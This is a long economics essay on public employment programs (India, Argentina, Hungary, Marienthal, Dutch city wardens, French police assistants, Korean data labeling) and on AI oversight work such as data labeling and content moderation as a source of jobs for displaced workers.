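Argentina started Plan Jefes y Jefas de Hogar Desocupados, a program for unemployed heads of household, after its economy collapsed. In *Social Protection in a Crisis*, Galasso and Ravallion estimated its effect by comparing participants with similar applicants who had not yet been paid. The program drew as many people from outside the labor force as from those who would otherwise have been unemployed, so unemployment fell by only one person for every two it took from these two groups. Some of those outside the labor force had perhaps given up looking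 after losing a job, and hiring them would count as absorption, but others had not wanted work before the program offered it. Many payments also went to families who did not qualify, while some who did qualify got nothing.

India's 2005 employment guarantee law entitled each rural household to 100 days of paid work a year. Even in the pandemic year 2020–21, when participation reached a record high, participating households averaged only about 50 days. Ideas for India reports that few workers could get the full 100 days on demand, and that wages often came late. Most participants used the program to supplement other work, and its budget limited work that was supposed to be available on demand.

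The VB–G RAM G Act of 2025 replaced the old law on July 1, 2026, and Odisha Diary's *Viksit Bharat–G RAM G* (2026) called it a significant reform in October. The act raises the guarantee to 125 days of work and sets a minimum wage of 300 rupees a day. Average pay rose by just over 10 percent, according to IANS. The Pioneer's *VB-G RAM G Act comes into force* (2026) reports that the central government gave the states about 957 billion rupees in interim funding to keep projects running and wages paid during the change.

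The states' share of the cost of the extra days is in dispute. The law moves 40 percent of the funding onto the states, according to The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*, but activists cited by Nitnaware (2026) in *States may have to bear up to 90% of VB-GRAMG cost* claim that the real share could approach 90 percent. If they are right, poor states will have a strong reason to open fewer projects, despite the law's promise of more days of work.

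Defenders of the change say the old program wasted money. In ProKerala's *VB-G RAM G guarantees 125 days of rural employment* (2026), the chief minister of Rajasthan alleged fake job cards, manipulated attendance records and roads that did not last. The new law is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on employment.

Hungary expanded its public works while cutting assistance for the long-term unemployed to 22,800 forints a month. The public works wage was well above that but well below the minimum wage, which gave people a reason to join and, in principle, to leave for an ordinary job. But in the mid-2010s only about one participant in eight had an ordinary job six months after leaving the program. Official surveys count public workers as employed, and in 2016 they were about as numerous as the officially unemployed, so the program made Hungary's unemployment rate look much better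 than its private job market. Enrolment fell below 100,000 by about 2020, after private employers ran short of workers and the government cut places.

### The experiment in Andhra Pradesh

Critics of India's job guarantee have long argued that a well-run version would crowd out private employment by drawing workers into public jobs. Researchers who compared districts to test this reached opposite conclusions, and their results were hard to interpret because the program worked much better in some places than in others.

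Muralidharan and colleagues ran an experiment with the government of Andhra Pradesh, a state in southeastern India that was introducing Smartcards, which used biometric data to confirm workers' identities when they collected wages from a public employment program. The economists randomized the order in which 157 subdistricts, with an average population of 62,500, received the cards. Two years later, before the last subdistricts had them, they surveyed about 5,000 households registered for the program. The cards had reduced theft and delays and made program work easier to get, without increasing spending. The comparison therefore measures the effect of delivering more of the work and wages the government had already promised.

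The size of the subdistricts mattered because if the economists had given cards to randomly chosen individuals, any rise in local wages would also have reached their neighbors without cards, and a comparison of the two groups would have missed it. Even using whole subdistricts did not fully solve this problem, because wages also rose in nearby places without cards. The direct comparison showed a 6.5 percent rise in private wages. After adding 4.1 points for the spillover, the economists estimated the full effect at 10.6 percent.

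Private employment rose as well. The survey asked about June, when program work is at its peak, and the estimates below allow for spillovers.

| Days in June | Without the reform | Change due to the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Program work | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| Private work | 7.1 | +1.4 |
| Idle or unpaid | 18 | −2.4 |

Registered households' earnings rose by about 13 percent, and program wages accounted for only a tenth of the gain. In a later version of the paper, Muralidharan and colleagues put the increase at 14 percent, with 86 percent of it coming from outside the program.

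Employers normally hire fewer people when wages rise. The economists' main explanation for the opposite result is that a few landowners do most of the hiring in many villages. Suppose a landowner employs ten people at 100 rupees a day, and an eleventh would come only for 105. If the owner has to pay everyone the same, the eleventh worker costs 105 rupees plus 5 more for each of the other ten, or 155. The owner won't hire that worker to add 130 rupees to the value of the harvest. Now suppose that public work becomes easier to get and nobody will work for less than 105. The owner has to pay the first ten workers 105 each with or without an eleventh, so the eleventh costs only 105 and gets the job.

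Two findings support this explanation. The lowest wage workers said they would accept rose along with actual wages, and private employment grew most in villages where a few people owned most of the land. But the economists estimate that concentrated landownership accounts for only 35 percent of the growth in private employment.

The experiment is strong evidence against the critics, because private work increased where the guarantee improved. But June is the month when the program has the most influence, and the survey left out the half of rural households that had not registered, including many of the landowners who paid the higher wages. The mechanism also depends on workers having few employers to choose from, so it is probably weaker for office workers in large cities. The 2025 act may weaken it in India too, because it requires states to suspend projects for a total of 60 days a year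 around sowing and harvest, when landowners most need workers.

### The Marienthal job guarantee

Marienthal is part of Gramatneusiedl, a municipality in Lower Austria. Its one large factory closed in the Great Depression, and in 1933 the social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published a famous study of what mass unemployment did to the residents. In October 2020 the public employment service chose Marienthal for a pilot that guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months.

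Participants began with about eight weeks of training and counseling. If a private employer then hired them, the employment service paid all of the labor costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. The others got jobs at a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and built a bike trail. The enterprise adapted jobs to people's health, experience and family duties. Nobody lost benefits for refusing a job, yet everyone who received an offer after the training accepted it. Of the 112 people eligible over the life of the program, 80 found work: 45 at the enterprise, 22 in subsidized private jobs and 13 in private jobs without a subsidy.

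Kasy and Lehner helped design the pilot so that they could measure its effects. They sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs, matched as closely as possible on age, sex, education, health and employment history, and drew lots to decide which member of each pair would start four months before the other. By February 2021 the early starters had been employed for 53 percent of the days since the program began, compared with 6 percent for the people still waiting. The early starters' average monthly income was €1,280, compared with €888 for the waiting group.

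A lottery among participants can't show whether the program took jobs from other residents. To test for this, Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a synthetic control, a weighted average of similar towns that had closely matched its unemployment over the previous ten years. They fixed the weights before the program began, so they couldn't adjust them to get a better result. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to this average, to less than 1 percent of the working-age population. The drop was larger than in any of the 25 comparison towns.

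If the program had simply taken work from other people, short-term unemployment would have risen by about the same amount, from 3 to 4.5 percent. It did not rise noticeably. Kasy and Lehner conclude that there was no crowding out, and they explain this with a model in which regular employers hire N₁ workers, the program employs N₂, and the town's output is f(N₁, N₂). Collective agreements fix the regular wage w₁, and employers hire until one more worker adds just that much to output, so f₁ = w₁. If the program then adds workers, the effect on regular jobs is

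∂N₁/∂N₂ = −f₁₂/f₁₁

f₁₁ is negative because each additional regular worker adds less than the one before. Whether the program creates or displaces regular jobs therefore depends on f₁₂, the effect of an extra program worker on the value of a regular one. If program workers prune hedges that a local firm would have pruned, f₁₂ is negative and regular jobs disappear. If they build a bike trail that brings customers to a café, f₁₂ is positive and the café may hire. The results in Gramatneusiedl suggest that f₁₂ is near zero.

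The evidence against full crowding out is stronger than the evidence against moderate crowding out. Total unemployment fell by about one point relative to the synthetic control, but roughly three in ten comparison towns had an equally large relative fall without any program. Unemployment in such small places varies a lot by chance.

Kasy and Lehner also checked whether the promise of a job after nine months made newly unemployed people search less. In their model, people search harder the more they would gain from finding a job. They gain less as the guaranteed job gets closer, so they should search less and less. But among people who had been unemployed for less than nine months, those in Gramatneusiedl found work faster than those in the control towns, at every duration. Kasy and Lehner had not planned this comparison, and chance may explain some of the difference, but there is no sign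 of the slower job finding that the model predicts.

### Net absorption in Marienthal

These results make it possible to estimate net absorption, the jobs created minus deadweight and crowding out. Over about three and a half years, the average participant was employed for 771 days. Similar long-term unemployed people in the control towns averaged 216 days, so about 28 percent of the participants' employment would have happened anyway (216 / 771).

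On an average day, about 38 of the 62 original participants had a job of some kind. With a deadweight of 0.28 and no crowding out, that gives

N = 38.3 × (1 − 0.28 − 0) ≈ 28 jobs

The program cost the employment service €242 a month more per participant than the benefits and ordinary programs in the control towns. With 28 net jobs, that is about €540 a month per net job. The town's unemployment figures do not rule out that a quarter of the jobs replaced other jobs. In that case N, the number of net jobs, would be 38.3 × (1 − 0.28 − 0.25) ≈ 18, and each would cost about €830 a month.

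Few programs would do this well. Deadweight was low because the program took only people who had been out of work for at least nine months, and very few of them were finding jobs on their own. Young graduates who have just failed to get an office job are much more likely to find something else, so a program for them would have higher deadweight. Crowding out would probably also rise with size, because it is easier for a town to find 45 people useful work that no business already does than for a country to find such work for a million.

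### Why participants seldom move into regular jobs

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 857 estimates from 207 studies of programs for the unemployed, covering training, job search help, subsidies to private employers and public employment. The studies compared participants with similar people who had not taken part. For all program types combined, participants' employment rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than the comparison group's up to a year after the program, 5.4 points higher after one to two years, and 8.7 points higher after more than two years.

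Public employment had little or no effect at any of these horizons, and sometimes a negative one. The effects of training started small and grew over time, while those of job search assistance stayed about the same. Only 9 percent of the estimates are for public employment, which governments have used less over the years, perhaps because of results like these.

One likely reason, which Card and colleagues discuss in connection with training and private subsidies, is that people in a program spend their time on it instead of looking for a job. Economists call this lock-in. Training can make up for the lost time by teaching new skills, but a year of raking leaves in a public job teaches little that a private employer would pay for. Even ordinary work experience is unlikely to raise a low-skilled worker's wages by more than 2 or 3 percent a year, according to evidence that Card and colleagues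 cite.

Better pay can make lock-in worse. In Kasy and Lehner's model, participants who prefer the guaranteed job to a regular one stop looking altogether. Governments therefore face a tradeoff, because low pay does little for people who have lost good jobs and high pay gives them less reason to leave. In places such as the villages where many Hungarian public workers lived, there may also be few private jobs to move into, however hard people search.

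The Marienthal pilot is a partial exception. Its participants worked 198 days in regular, unsubsidized jobs, 17 percent more than the 169 days in the control towns, and self-employment rose from 8 days to 17. The pilot combined public jobs with coaching and wage subsidies for private jobs, so the public jobs may not have caused these gains.

The meta-analysis measures success by whether participants have jobs after the program ends. By that standard, a program that employs a million people through a slump and then returns them to the job market no better off has failed. Absorbing workers temporarily is still a reasonable defense of programs like the WPA, which ended when regular jobs came back. That defense is less useful if AI removes some kinds of work permanently, because the government would then have to keep paying. At an assumed $60,000 per place, employing 1.5 million Americans would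 cost $90 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of national output. The United States could afford that, but every Congress would have to approve the spending.

Card and colleagues also found that programs of all types help women and the long-term unemployed more than average, and young people less. The programs tend to work better when unemployment is high, though this may be because different people join in a recession. Nearly all the studies measure only what happens to participants, so a program could look successful by helping them get jobs that others would have filled.

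### A job or the same money in cash

A government that only wants to keep people out of poverty could send them money without requiring work. The best evidence for providing jobs instead comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh, where Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly assigned 745 Rohingya adults to three groups. One group received a weekly cash payment, another received a surveying job that paid the same amount, and the third received neither.

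Work improved psychosocial well-being far more than cash did. In an earlier version of the study, Hussam and colleagues reported that the cash produced no improvement, although each weekly payment was more than twice participants' savings. The benefits of work went mainly to men. Sixty-six percent of the workers were willing to give up cash payments to keep working temporarily without pay.

Participants in Marienthal reported similar gains. They scored higher than people still waiting for a job on a scale of what work provides besides income, such as regular activity and the respect of others. Jahoda had based this list of benefits partly on what the town's unemployed lacked in the 1930s. Physical health, anxiety and depression did not clearly improve. A year later, participants still had most of their gains compared with people in the control towns.

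Supporters of cash reply that it is cheaper, because it needs no worksites, tools or supervisors, and that it leaves people free to look for a better job, study or care for their families. The Marienthal accounts only partly support the cost argument. Up to the end of 2022, the program cost €388 a month more per participant than the control towns spent, and it raised participants' incomes by €390. A cash payment that raised incomes as much would have cost about the same. But the program also took up much of participants' week, which cash would have left free.

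The point about job search is harder to judge, because the refugee experiment could not test it. Rohingya refugees may not legally take formal jobs in Bangladesh and cannot travel freely to look for informal ones, so the free time of those who received cash was of little use for finding work. An unemployed accountant can use free time to apply for jobs, so lock-in does more harm. Marienthal does not settle the question either, because people in its control towns received ordinary benefits, not an extra payment equal to the participants' gain.

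The value of a public job probably depends on how long someone has been out of work. People who have gone years without a job are unlikely to find one by searching longer, so they give up few opportunities by taking a public job, and they gain a routine and an income. Recent graduates whom firms have stopped hiring would probably gain more from six months of searching or training on a cash allowance than from six months in a public job, unless the job teaches something employers want.

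## Public jobs as wardens, guards and data labelers

Some governments have created public jobs that are closer to AI oversight than road building is. Dutch cities hired unemployed people as street wardens, the French police hired young people as assistants, and South Korea paid people to label the data used to train AI systems. These programs offer evidence on where the workers went afterward and whether the jobs outlasted the subsidy.

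### City wardens in the Netherlands

Dutch cities created the city warden, or *stadswacht*, to tackle petty crime and long-term unemployment together. *Stadswachten* (Hauber, Hofstra and colleagues, 1994) evaluated the projects for the Ministry of Justice. The first began in 1989, and 28 were running by the end of 1993.

Wardens walked through the city center in pairs, in uniforms that usually resembled police uniforms. They gave directions, reported damage and told cyclists to get off their bikes on pedestrian streets. They carried no weapons and had no more legal power than any other citizen, so if a driver refused to move a badly parked car, they could only report it. Most encounters lasted a minute or less. Cyclists nearly always got off when told to, but quite a few told researchers, out of the warden's hearing, that they would ride there again.

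People felt safer in every city, but the effect on crime was mixed. In Dordrecht, recorded crime fell by 17 percent in the center, where wardens patrolled, but rose in the city as a whole, so some of it had probably moved out of the center. In Nijmegen, car break-ins rose only when the wardens were off duty. Three other places showed no clear trend. Asked to choose between 15 wardens and five police officers, almost 60 percent of shoppers chose the police.

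Most cities hired fewer wardens than they had planned. The pay put people off, some applicants failed a background check or did not meet the subsidy's conditions, and wardens had a reputation for being powerless. The two aims also conflicted, because a warden who found a regular job left a gap in the patrols.

The share of wardens who moved into regular jobs varied widely. It was usually around 80 percent in cities that offered one-year contracts, though only 33 percent in Leeuwarden's first year. Where wardens could stay indefinitely, it was 87 percent in Zwolle, 16 percent in Utrecht and 13 percent in Amsterdam. Hauber and colleagues warn against comparing these figures because the cities had different job markets, but they conclude that more than half of all wardens found regular work. That is hard to reconcile with Amsterdam's figures, since only about 60 of its 450 wardens found regular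 work. For the overall share to exceed half, the other cities would have had to place, for example, 80 percent of more than 550 wardens.

The best evidence on individual wardens comes from *Stadswacht Nijmegen aan het werk* (van Burik and Loef, 1993), a study of the first 49 people to leave the Nijmegen warden project. Most had been out of work for at least three years before they joined, and 21 for more than six. They patrolled for up to a year while studying for a security diploma. In April 1993, 65 percent of them had work, compared with 22 percent of 35 people who had answered the same recruitment drives and met the subsidy's conditions but had not become wardens.

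This comparison makes the project look somewhat better than it was. The organizers had turned down some of the comparison group as unsuitable, and more of that group were over 40. The 65 percent also includes four people who were applying for jobs they were likely to get, and without them the share is below 60 percent. But the comparison group had more education and work experience. The gap is wide enough that the project probably did help, which makes it unusual among public employment programs.

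It succeeded partly because four security firms had agreed in advance to hire wardens who finished the year. In a survey, 13 of the 23 former wardens who had found work were guards, doormen, receptionists or prison officers. Nijmegen also ran a similar scheme that placed 35 unemployed people in homes for the elderly, but none of them got a regular job through it because the homes had no vacancies. By 1993, two of the four security firms were refusing to take anyone until they had work available. Van Burik and Loef asked 12 employers how well the warden project prepared people, and three were positive and five negative. One complaint was that former wardens were not used to working alone.

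The number of wardens grew quickly after 1995, when a new national subsidy for the long-term unemployed began to pay for many of the posts. The subsidized posts were known as Melkert jobs, after the minister who introduced the subsidy. Eikenaar (2017) reports in *Municipal disorder policing* that 115 municipalities together employed at least 2,000 wardens in 1996, all of them previously long-term unemployed. Former managers told Eikenaar that providing jobs mattered more than public safety in those years, and that many police officers looked down on the wardens.

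From 2004 the government phased out the subsidy, and cities had to decide whether to pay for street patrols themselves. Most chose to, but they wanted officers who could fine people. A Rotterdam manager recalled that the city regarded its 550 wardens as "worthless" and planned to hire 250 tougher officers. Some cities gradually turned wardens into enforcement officers, while others relied more on new recruits. By the time of Eikenaar's study, the Netherlands had about 3,600 municipal enforcement officers, more than it had wardens in 1996.

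Municipal law enforcement is now an established occupation in the Netherlands. Van Stokkom and Foekens (2015), in *Municipal law enforcement officers*, found that the officers had become more professional, and that in Amsterdam and Ede they did much the same work as the police when calming conflicts. According to NL Times' *Municipal enforcement officers*, the officers were due to gain new powers in June 2026, including issuing warnings.

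Many Dutch people regard the Melkert jobs as a failure. Mosselman and Muysken (2024) disagree in *Melkert jobs, a unique experiment*. They argue that the jobs improved public services and gave basic work to people the government would otherwise have left without any. Their defense is reasonable if the aim was to employ people who had little chance of finding other work.

### Security assistants in France

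A French law of October 1997 let the state recruit people aged 18 to 25 as security assistants (*adjoints de sécurité*), who work alongside police officers. The plan was part of a wider program of subsidized youth jobs. In *emplois jeunes*, a written reply to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the interior ministry said it would hire 20,000 assistants within three years, on five-year contracts.

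The assistants received visitors at police stations, did crime prevention work and supported patrols, but could not investigate crimes. They trained for ten weeks, longer than anyone else in the youth jobs program. By the early 2000s the police had recruited 27,400 assistants, of whom about 13,100 were then in post. The same share of today's American population would be about 75,000 people, which is less than five months of AI job losses at the rate Goldman Sachs estimated.

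The ministry later described the scheme as a first chance for young people with few or no qualifications, but its own figures, in a reply to the Assemblée nationale, suggest that many of the places went to others. Although the job required no diploma, 61 percent of the assistants had reached at least the level of the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school. Only 5 percent had no education beyond compulsory schooling. Jobs open to everyone can easily go to better-educated applicants, which favors displaced graduates over displaced clerks.

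The ministry also told the Assemblée nationale that 78 percent of those who had left the scheme had found a job. It was defending the program against a critic and gave no comparison group. French unemployment fell in the late 1990s, so many of these young people would probably have found work anyway. Van Burik and Loef's figure of 65 percent is lower but more informative, because they also measured how many similar people found work without the project.

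Becoming a police officer was harder than becoming an assistant. The ministry ruled out transferring assistants into the regular force because recruits had to pass a competitive exam. It first set aside 40 percent of the vacancies for them, according to a reply to the Assemblée nationale, and later they shared half the places in a second exam with police cadets and volunteer gendarmes. A police union had warned early on that the force could not take them all. By the 2010s, assistants worked on three-year contracts, renewable once. A deputy then told the Assemblée nationale that more than half of them had to leave the police after six years because they had not passed the exam. The deputy was arguing for easier entry, so the figure may not be neutral.

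The scheme continued after the youth jobs program ended. During the 2012–2017 parliament, the ministry told the Assemblée nationale that there were still about 11,000 security assistants, whom it considered essential to the police.

### Public posts in China

China had a much larger problem in the late 1990s, when state firms laid off millions of workers. In 1998 the government started a Re-employment Project that was supposed to provide training, job search help and living allowances. According to *The Precarity of Layoffs and State Compensation*, many workers received no money, and within a few years the share who found new jobs had fallen below 20 percent.

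Local governments in China also create "public welfare posts", some of which involve guarding. Shandong province had created 409,700 such posts by 2022, according to Women of China, four-fifths of them in rural areas, where other jobs are scarce. The city of Linyi used nearly 3,000 people to patrol forests and prevent fires. These figures show that a government can create many posts, but they don't measure how many of the people in them would otherwise have been unemployed.

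Chinese graduates now compete for low-paid community jobs funded by local governments. Caixin Global's *Chinese Graduates Swarm Grassroots Jobs as Government Hiring Shrinks* (2026) describes an art graduate with a master's degree who studied full time for a month and applied for three government-related jobs. Only the community worker application led to an interview, and there were roughly 100 applicants for each vacancy. National ministries were encouraging graduates to take such posts while local governments were cutting recruitment. These jobs can therefore become scarcer as more people need them.

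### Data labeling in South Korea

South Korea's Digital New Deal, announced in 2020 during the pandemic, is the only one of these programs that created AI work. One part, the Digital Dam, paid for collecting and labeling data. A labeler might draw a box around every pedestrian in a street photograph so that a self-driving car can learn to recognize people. The news video *Korean New Deal to create jobs through 'data labeling' for AI* put the target at about 390,000 jobs, three-quarters of them in labeling, and suggested that the work would suit retirees and women on career breaks. Jo's *AI Training Data Construction Project Officially Launched* reported that the science ministry committed 2.5 trillion won over six years to its training data project.

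The ministry's first figures, which an opposition lawmaker obtained and published, were far below the target. *62% of 'Digital New Deal' Workers Earn Less Than 500,000 Won Monthly* (Cha, 2021) reports that the projects provided 38,882 jobs between September and December 2020. Of these, 31,395 went to crowdworkers, who do small tasks online and worked an average of only 41 hours a month. Their combined hours equaled about 7,400 full-time jobs.

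Three-quarters of the crowdworkers earned less than 500,000 won (roughly $430) a month in that period, probably more because they lacked hours than because hourly pay was low. At the 2020 minimum wage of 8,590 won an hour, 41 hours of work would earn about 350,000 won. In the first eight months of 2021, when there were 9,157 crowdworkers, the share earning less than 500,000 won fell to half.

About 40 percent of the crowdworkers in 2021 already had a job, so deadweight was at least 0.4. Even if the labeling work had replaced no other jobs, net absorption would have been at most 9,157 × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 5,500 jobs, most of them part-time. The program had promised to create employment, though the extra income may still have helped people who already had work.

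Critics also doubted the quality of the data. In Asia Economy's *Poor Operation of Data Dam... Inefficient Collection and Lack of Control Tower* (2021), another lawmaker complained that labelers were short-term part-timers with only one or two hours of training. MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026) reports on a government audit of the 908 datasets that the science ministry funded between 2017 and 2024, which cost more than 1.6 trillion won. The auditors found that agencies had duplicated one another's work, and that labeling errors and mismatched files made some public datasets difficult or impossible to use. The audit partly supports the lawmaker's complaint, although poor management could produce the same errors with well-trained workers.

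Public funding has since shrunk and moved toward more skilled work. A related subsidy, which helps small firms buy and process data, fell from 265.7 billion won in 2022 to 9.35 billion in 2026, according to Digital Today. The 2026 call for training data offered 6.6 billion won for ten projects, mostly to produce examples of logical reasoning. One contractor, CrowdWorks, is to build 10,000 of these examples, which a language model and human experts will check (Shin, 2026, *CrowdWorks, Inc. Wins Contract for AI Hub Inference Data Project*). A retiree with two hours of training could draw boxes around pedestrians but could contribute little to a project like this.

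### Why some posts lasted

The table compares the three programs with the best records on scale, access, quality and source of demand.

| Program | Scale | Access | Quality | Source of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch city wardens | At least 2,000 in 1996 | Long-term unemployed people, after four to eight weeks of basic training | Low pay, for one year or indefinitely | Job subsidies, then city budgets for enforcement officers |
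| French security assistants | About 13,100 in the early 2000s | People under 26 at first, with no diploma required | Contracts of five years, later up to six | The state, which needed police staff |
| Korean data labeling | 31,395 crowdworkers in late 2020 | Almost anyone, after an hour or two of training | About 41 hours a month in 2020 | A government budget for AI data |

In the Netherlands and France, the posts lasted because people wanted the services as well as the jobs. Dutch residents complained about litter, bad parking and rowdy teenagers, and city councils were willing to pay for patrols themselves when the job subsidy ended. The French police had come to depend on their assistants. Korean officials also wanted the data, but they needed each photograph labeled only once, and AI developers soon needed data that amateurs could not produce.

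The Dutch posts had to change a great deal to survive. Cities were willing to pay for patrols by people who could issue fines, but that work required more training and was less suitable for the long-term unemployed. The same could happen to AI oversight. A government could pay unemployed people to watch AI systems, but employers that later had to pay for the work themselves might keep only overseers who could find errors and had the authority to act on them, which would exclude many of the original watchers.

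France kept its police assistant jobs open to beginners by making them temporary. The police always employ thousands of assistants, but each one has to leave after a few years. This gives many young people experience without adding permanent jobs, and it works best when other employers want the skills the assistants have learned. Nijmegen's wardens had skills that security firms wanted because the firms needed guards.

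## AI oversight work as it exists now

The South Korean crowdworkers who drew boxes around pedestrians were doing an early form of AI oversight work, the paid checking and correcting of AI systems. Private companies now pay for far more of it than the Korean government did. It falls into six kinds:

- Labeling and rating model output: people mark up the data a model learns from, or score its answers.
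- Content moderation: people decide whether posts stay online, often after software has flagged them.
- Review of individual AI decisions: an employee confirms or overturns what a system recommends, such as refusing a loan.
- Remote assistance: a worker at a distant desk helps a driverless car or a robot that is stuck.
- Governance, audit and compliance for AI: staff write a company's rules for its AI systems, test the systems against legal standards and keep the records.
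- Directing and reviewing AI agents: as part of an existing job, an employee gives tasks to programs that can carry out many steps by themselves, and checks the results.

Labeling and content moderation fit the definition of AI oversight loosely. Someone who outlines pedestrians in images is training a model more than checking it, and a moderator judges what people post as well as what software has done. Both belong in the count because they probably supply most of the jobs that exist only for AI oversight.

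As with compliance work, AI oversight creates no openings for displaced workers when employers add it to existing jobs. An insurer that wants a person to check its AI system's decisions can hire a reviewer or assign the checking to a claims handler it already employs.

The US government's list of occupations has no separate entry for data labelers, content moderators or remote vehicle assistants, so official statistics are little help. Most figures on this work come from companies and from groups that campaign against them.

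### Labeling and rating model output

Large technology companies buy much of their labeling from suppliers. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, linked Amazon to 18 data firms, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. Some suppliers, such as Appen and TELUS Digital, employ or contract their own staff. Platforms such as Scale AI and Mercor pay a large pool of people by the project.

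The most detailed US count is in Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which estimates that the industry provided "earning opportunities" for nearly 200,000 people in 2024, plus 9,000 full-time jobs. Scale AI, a data annotation vendor, commissioned the study, which reached the larger figure by extrapolating from Scale AI's own data to the whole market.

Two hundred thousand positions would roughly match a year of AI job losses at the rate Goldman Sachs estimated, but few of them pay enough to live on. The industry's American revenue in 2024 was between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion. If companies had paid all of it to those 200,000 people, each would have received an average of between $13,500 and $25,000.

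Oxford Economics also surveyed 914 people who work through Outlier, Scale AI's platform. More than half spent less than 20 hours a week on it, and 9 percent spent 40 hours or more. Half had other work: 23 percent had a full-time job, 12 percent a part-time job, and 15 percent were self-employed. If the sample is typical, deadweight is at least 0.5 and net absorption is at most 100,000 people, most of them part-time. The 16 percent who had only freelance work and were looking for a job most resemble displaced workers, and would number about 32,000 across the industry.

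The study's headline claim is that 94 percent of annotators have other professional or academic activities. That figure includes job hunters, full-time caregivers and retired people, so it makes annotators sound better off than they are.

A survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the nonprofit TechEquity, published as *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, had bleaker results. Eighty-six percent worried about meeting their bills, and a quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, according to CWA. Neither this sample nor Scale AI's can be taken to represent the whole workforce, because a union more easily reaches people with grievances and Scale AI reaches people who are content enough to keep logging in.

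Unpaid time also lowers the hourly rate. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, who trained AI systems from home in Britain for $15 an hour, a few cents above the minimum wage at the time. In three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he actually earned $11.25 an hour.

Worldwide totals are much rougher. AlgorithmWatch refers to hundreds of thousands of people who do AI training. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, refers to millions of data workers, but it uses a wider definition that includes data collection and content moderation. Neither figure is precise enough to show whether the workforce is growing.

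According to GIZ, most of these workers are between 20 and 35, and many have degrees but could not find a suitable job at home. India, the Philippines and Kenya are among the main locations. Many workers have contracts of less than six months or no contract beyond the current task, and some Kenyan employers set contracts to expire just before workers qualify for regular benefits. Press reports from 2023 said that contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans had earned less than $2 an hour for similar work.

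Labeling has therefore probably absorbed some unemployed graduates in Nairobi and Manila. However, their trouble finding work mostly began before generative AI, and these jobs do little to help an American or French graduate who can't get an office job because of AI. Companies can also get labeling done without creating new jobs. Uber, for example, has started offering small data tasks to its drivers in the United States and, since September 2025, in 12 Indian cities.

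### Dismissals and the move to expert labelers

Labelers can lose their work with almost no notice. In September 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, dismissed about 500 people from its data annotation team, its largest. Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* reports that they found out by email late on a Friday night, and that the team's Slack channel shrank from 1,500 members to just over 1,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* also puts the number dismissed at 500 or more.

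xAI was not giving up on human labelers. Its email explained that it no longer needed most of its "generalist AI tutors", and the company announced plans for ten times as many specialists. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* draws the same line between general labelers, who annotate large generic datasets, and experts, who annotate material from their own field.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, explains why demand shifted. Chatbots that learned from general ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works, which lets a model learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals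 who list what good work in their field requires. For a summary of a lease, the list might require the rent, the end date and any penalty for leaving early. Someone who can only say which of two summaries reads better could not write that list. South Korea's public funding for training data has also shifted toward professional expertise.

Mercor is the best-known broker of expert labeling. It was founded in 2023, and investors valued it at $10 billion two years later. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, or about $130 each. That is roughly three hours' work at $45 an hour, the starting rate one Mercor recruiter advertised for copywriters. Rates elsewhere in the industry reach $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

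Some of these contractors are displaced workers. Bianet lists underemployed writers, people who recently earned advanced degrees and professionals who have lost corporate jobs, alongside people with full-time jobs. Futurism mentions Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who was laid off in 2024 and now does work for Mercor. But these accounts don't show what share of the 30,000 had lost a job, let alone lost it to AI.

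Dzieza's feature follows Katya, a pseudonym, who had moved from journalism into content marketing before AI took over much of that work too. She accepted a Mercor contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Several hundred people were already on the project, writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and criteria for judging answers. Katya liked the work and the pay, and began saving for a deposit on an apartment. Mercor paused the project after two days and canceled it a few days later. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes after signing, and she worked until she had to sleep.

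Another worker, a screenwriter, called it "the gig economy to the very extreme" in a passage that Longreads quotes. Dzieza also found that quick workers with the right expertise and some luck can earn decent money. At Mercor's average of about $130 a day, a contractor who worked every day of the year would make around $49,000, more than the median security guard earns. However, contractors are not guaranteed a year of work.

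The outsourcing firms are not necessarily safer. Sama, which employed labelers in Kenya and Uganda and had worked for Meta and OpenAI, is closing down and selling its assets. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November on Sama's letter to its creditors announcing the closure. Because the company blames lawsuits, its closure is weak evidence that demand for labeling has fallen.

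### Content moderation

Citing a 2024 source, GIZ reports that tens of thousands of moderators in the Philippines alone work for Western platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they use for each official EU language. These counts are hard to add up because one person can appear under several languages, and they leave out moderators who serve the rest of the world.

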